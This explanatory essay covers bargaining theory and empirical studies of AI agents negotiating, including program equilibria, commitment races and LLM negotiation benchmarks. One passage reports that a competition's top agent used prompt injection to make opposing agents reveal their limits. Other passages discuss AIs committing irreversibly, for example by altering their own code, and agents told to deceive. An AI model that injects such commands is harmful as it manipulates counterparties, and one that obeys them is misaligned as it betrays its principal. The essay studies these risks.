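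Rivals often keep competing while they negotiate, as two airlines might during a price war. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) studied bargaining in which each side's income during the dispute depends on how both behave. They found that costly delay is possible even if both sides know everything and reason perfectly, provided they are patient enough. Each airline might wait because it expects the other to demand more if it gives in early. Such a deadlock is only one possible outcome of the game, and others include an immediate deal.

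### Sales that should happen but don't

Even an ordinary sale can fail between two perfect negotiators. Suppose Ann owns a painting that Bob might buy. Each values it at somewhere between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and knows only their own value. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever Bob values the painting more, if both are free to walk away and no outsider subsidizes the deal. Ann always has some reason to overstate her value, and Bob to understate his.

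Ann and Bob could each write down a price and trade at the midpoint if Bob's price is at least as high as Ann's. In one equilibrium, Ann asks for $25 plus two thirds of her value, and Bob offers $8.33 plus two thirds of his. If the painting is worth $40 to her and $60 to him, she asks for $51.67 and he offers $48.33. They don't trade, so they miss a $20 gain even though neither made a mistake.

With these strategies they trade only if Bob values the painting at least $25 more than Ann does. They miss about 44 percent of the worthwhile sales but lose only about 16 percent of the possible gains, because the missed sales are the least valuable ones. No other procedure does better on average. The loss would disappear if Ann and Bob could each prove what the painting was worth to them, which is one reason AI agents might change how bargaining works.

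### Agents that can read each other's code

An actor's commitment is credible if others believe the actor will keep it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that is credibly committed to erasing any private information it receives. Ann and Bob could each let such a system inspect their finances and announce only whether a deal was possible. To prevent bluffing, the system would have to check the evidence itself instead of relying on what Ann and Bob told it.

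Agents that can read each other's code could go further. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two perfect players who choose separately both defect and get 1 each.

Now suppose each player submits a program to choose for them, and each program can read the other's code first. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Ann and Bob both submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If Bob switches to any other program, he gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*, a concept the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

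CliqueBot is fragile, since a single extra space in Bob's code would make it defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a sturdier program called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each might seem to need a proof about the other's proof, and so on without end.

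In the example of the new weapon, Bob could in principle hand control of his forces to a program that provably leaves Ann her share. But Ann would also need to know that the program was in control and that Bob couldn't replace it later, and she couldn't learn either from reading the code.

Code that both sides can read may make a deal enforceable, but the two sides still have to choose how to divide the prize. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), a program equilibrium can produce any feasible result that gives each player more than the other could hold them to. In the original dispute over territory, that means every split between 30 and 70.

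It is also very hard to prove anything about large neural networks. Language models can avoid this problem by writing short programs to bargain for them, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. In the first experiment, models read the code of 239 programs and judged whether each would always cooperate with a cooperative partner. The best model was right about 88 percent of the time. In the second, agents wrote programs to play against each other and could revise them after seeing the opponent's code. Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

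### Races to commit first

Commitments can also support threats. Suppose that before Ann and Bob meet to divide the territory, each can commit to taking at least 60 of the 100. If only one commits, the other accepts 40. If neither does, they split evenly. If both do, they go to war, which is worth 30 to each.

A player who visibly commits first gets 60. If neither player can see the other's choice and nothing indicates which of them should give way, in equilibrium each commits half the time. They then go to war a quarter of the time and average 45 each, although they are equally able and would each get 50 if neither could commit.

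Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that advanced AI systems could get into commitment races, in which the pressure to commit early would lead them to make binding decisions before they had thought enough. He thinks an AI could make a commitment binding by altering its own code. For example, two AIs might each commit to punishing anyone who made an unfair demand, then meet years later and find that they had different ideas of fairness.

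Suppose Ann's AI and Bob's AI have 100 computers to share, and Ann's can use all of them but Bob's can use at most 50. One standard of fairness, the Nash bargaining solution, maximizes the product of the two sides' gains and gives each AI 50 computers. Another, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could get, so Ann's gets about 67 and Bob's about 33. Both standards are respectable, but if each AI has committed to fighting for the one that suits it better, they demand 117 computers in total.

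One reply is that a capable AI would foresee this and choose a wiser commitment. Kokotajlo answers that the sides are collectively better off if they learn more before committing, but each still gains by committing first. He isn't certain the problem is serious. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is more hopeful about superintelligent AI, but accepts that whoever commits first seems to gain too much.

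Some partial remedies don't require the two sides to agree on what is fair. Each side could make its commitments binding only after a waiting period, so that it could withdraw them if they clashed with the other's. Or Ann could commit to refusing unfair demands only some of the time. If she considers 50 fair and Bob demands 60, she could refuse 40 percent of the time. Bob would then get 48 on average, less than if he had demanded 50, and a disagreement about fairness would lead to war less than half the time.

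Another approach is to make failed bargaining less harmful. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), researchers try to make an agent respond to a harmless threat exactly as it would to a harmful one. Bob could build an agent that cared as much about a worthless scale model of his factory as about the factory itself. Ann could then get as much by threatening the model as by threatening the factory. If bargaining failed and she carried out her threat against the model, Bob would still have his factory. This works only if Ann believes the agent cares about the model.

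### Language models at the bargaining table

The largest trial of negotiation between AI agents began as a competition in February 2025. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent and had every agent negotiate with every other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Their first analysis covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covers more than 180,000, according to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

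All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so only their instructions differed. Even the overall winner, which prepared carefully before making offers, failed to reach a deal in 19 percent of its negotiations, and that was among the lowest failure rates. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals but got less from each, while dominant agents got more from each deal.

The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, slipping commands into its messages that got opponents to reveal what they would accept. In the earlier example, this would be like Ann finding out how much a war would harm Bob. If copies of the same model are vulnerable to such tricks, a negotiation between them could become an easy win for whichever side thinks of attacking first.

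Negotiations between newer models end without a deal much less often. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, and the seller didn't. They took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The table shows the results of 2,160 negotiations in which each of nine models bargained with itself.

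| Models | Deals reached | Average rounds | Share of possible gains, ignoring delay | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0% |
| Three mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Three older, smaller models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Perfect play | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 0% |

The models took more than twice as many rounds as perfect players would. In each negotiation, Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each side would lose per round. After those losses, the models kept 66 percent of the possible gains, compared with 96 percent for perfect players. The flagship models usually found a good contract, but only after several rounds of offers and refusals.

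Identical negotiators did not necessarily split the gains evenly. The buyer took 91 percent when Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, 54 percent with Google's Gemini-3-Pro on both sides, and 38 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Liang and Xu don't know what causes these differences, though they suspect the companies' training methods. Making the first offer had little effect. Buyers got 54.1 percent when they went first and 52.8 percent when they didn't.

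Patience mattered more, as Rubinstein's model predicts, but its effect was smaller than it would be under perfect play. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer got 40 percent, compared with about 13 percent under perfect play. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 71 percent instead of 91. The AI models seem to settle closer to an even split, so a side with a strong position may not get the full benefit of it.

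A high deal rate doesn't show that an agent bargains well. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models negotiate prices with the same simulated opponent. When there was a price that suited both sides, 12 of the models reached a deal at least 95 percent of the time, but their average shares of the available gain ranged from 52 to 69 percent. A simple rule that gave up 30 percent of its remaining room with each offer made a deal 99.9 percent of the time but captured only 39 percent of the gain.

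The thirteenth model, GPT-4o-mini, closed only 52 percent of the possible deals. Vaccaro and colleagues used the same model, so some of the impasses in their competition may reflect an older model's weakness. Their instructions also told agents that they could walk away, whereas in Liang and Xu's experiment a deal was always possible and walking away was worth nothing.

In all these trials the worst result was a missed sale or a bad price. They show that well-matched models can negotiate without reaching a stalemate, but no agent could start a war, commit irreversibly to a threat or expect its rival to soon become much stronger. Theory predicts that even perfect negotiators might fail to reach a deal when such things are possible.

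### When a stronger model meets a weaker one

Liang and Xu also had GPT-5.2 bargain with GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same company. All 480 negotiations ended in a deal, but GPT-5.2 got better terms as both buyer and seller because it held out longer, which led GPT-5-mini to concede more. As the seller, GPT-5.2 kept about 65 percent of the gains and earned $931 on average, while GPT-5-mini kept 48 percent and earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2.

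Capability predicted results less well when the models came from different companies. The three flagship models reached a deal in all 1,440 of their negotiations with one another. Gemini-3-Pro did best, with 67 percent of the gains as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller. Qwen3-Max, which had left a large share of the gains to the buyer when it negotiated with itself, kept only 27 percent as a seller.

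Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when unequal agents bargain over real goods. Sixty-nine Anthropic employees listed belongings to sell and things they wanted to buy, and AI agents then bargained for them without further human involvement. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

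Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when an Opus agent was selling it and $38 when a Haiku agent was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had chosen.

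The people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a perfectly fair deal, participants gave an average of 4.05 to deals by Opus agents and 4.06 to deals by Haiku agents. A company could therefore lose money for years to a supplier with a better agent while both thought they were evenly matched. They could check by having their agents swap roles, as chess engines swap colors, and seeing whether the same agent did better in both.
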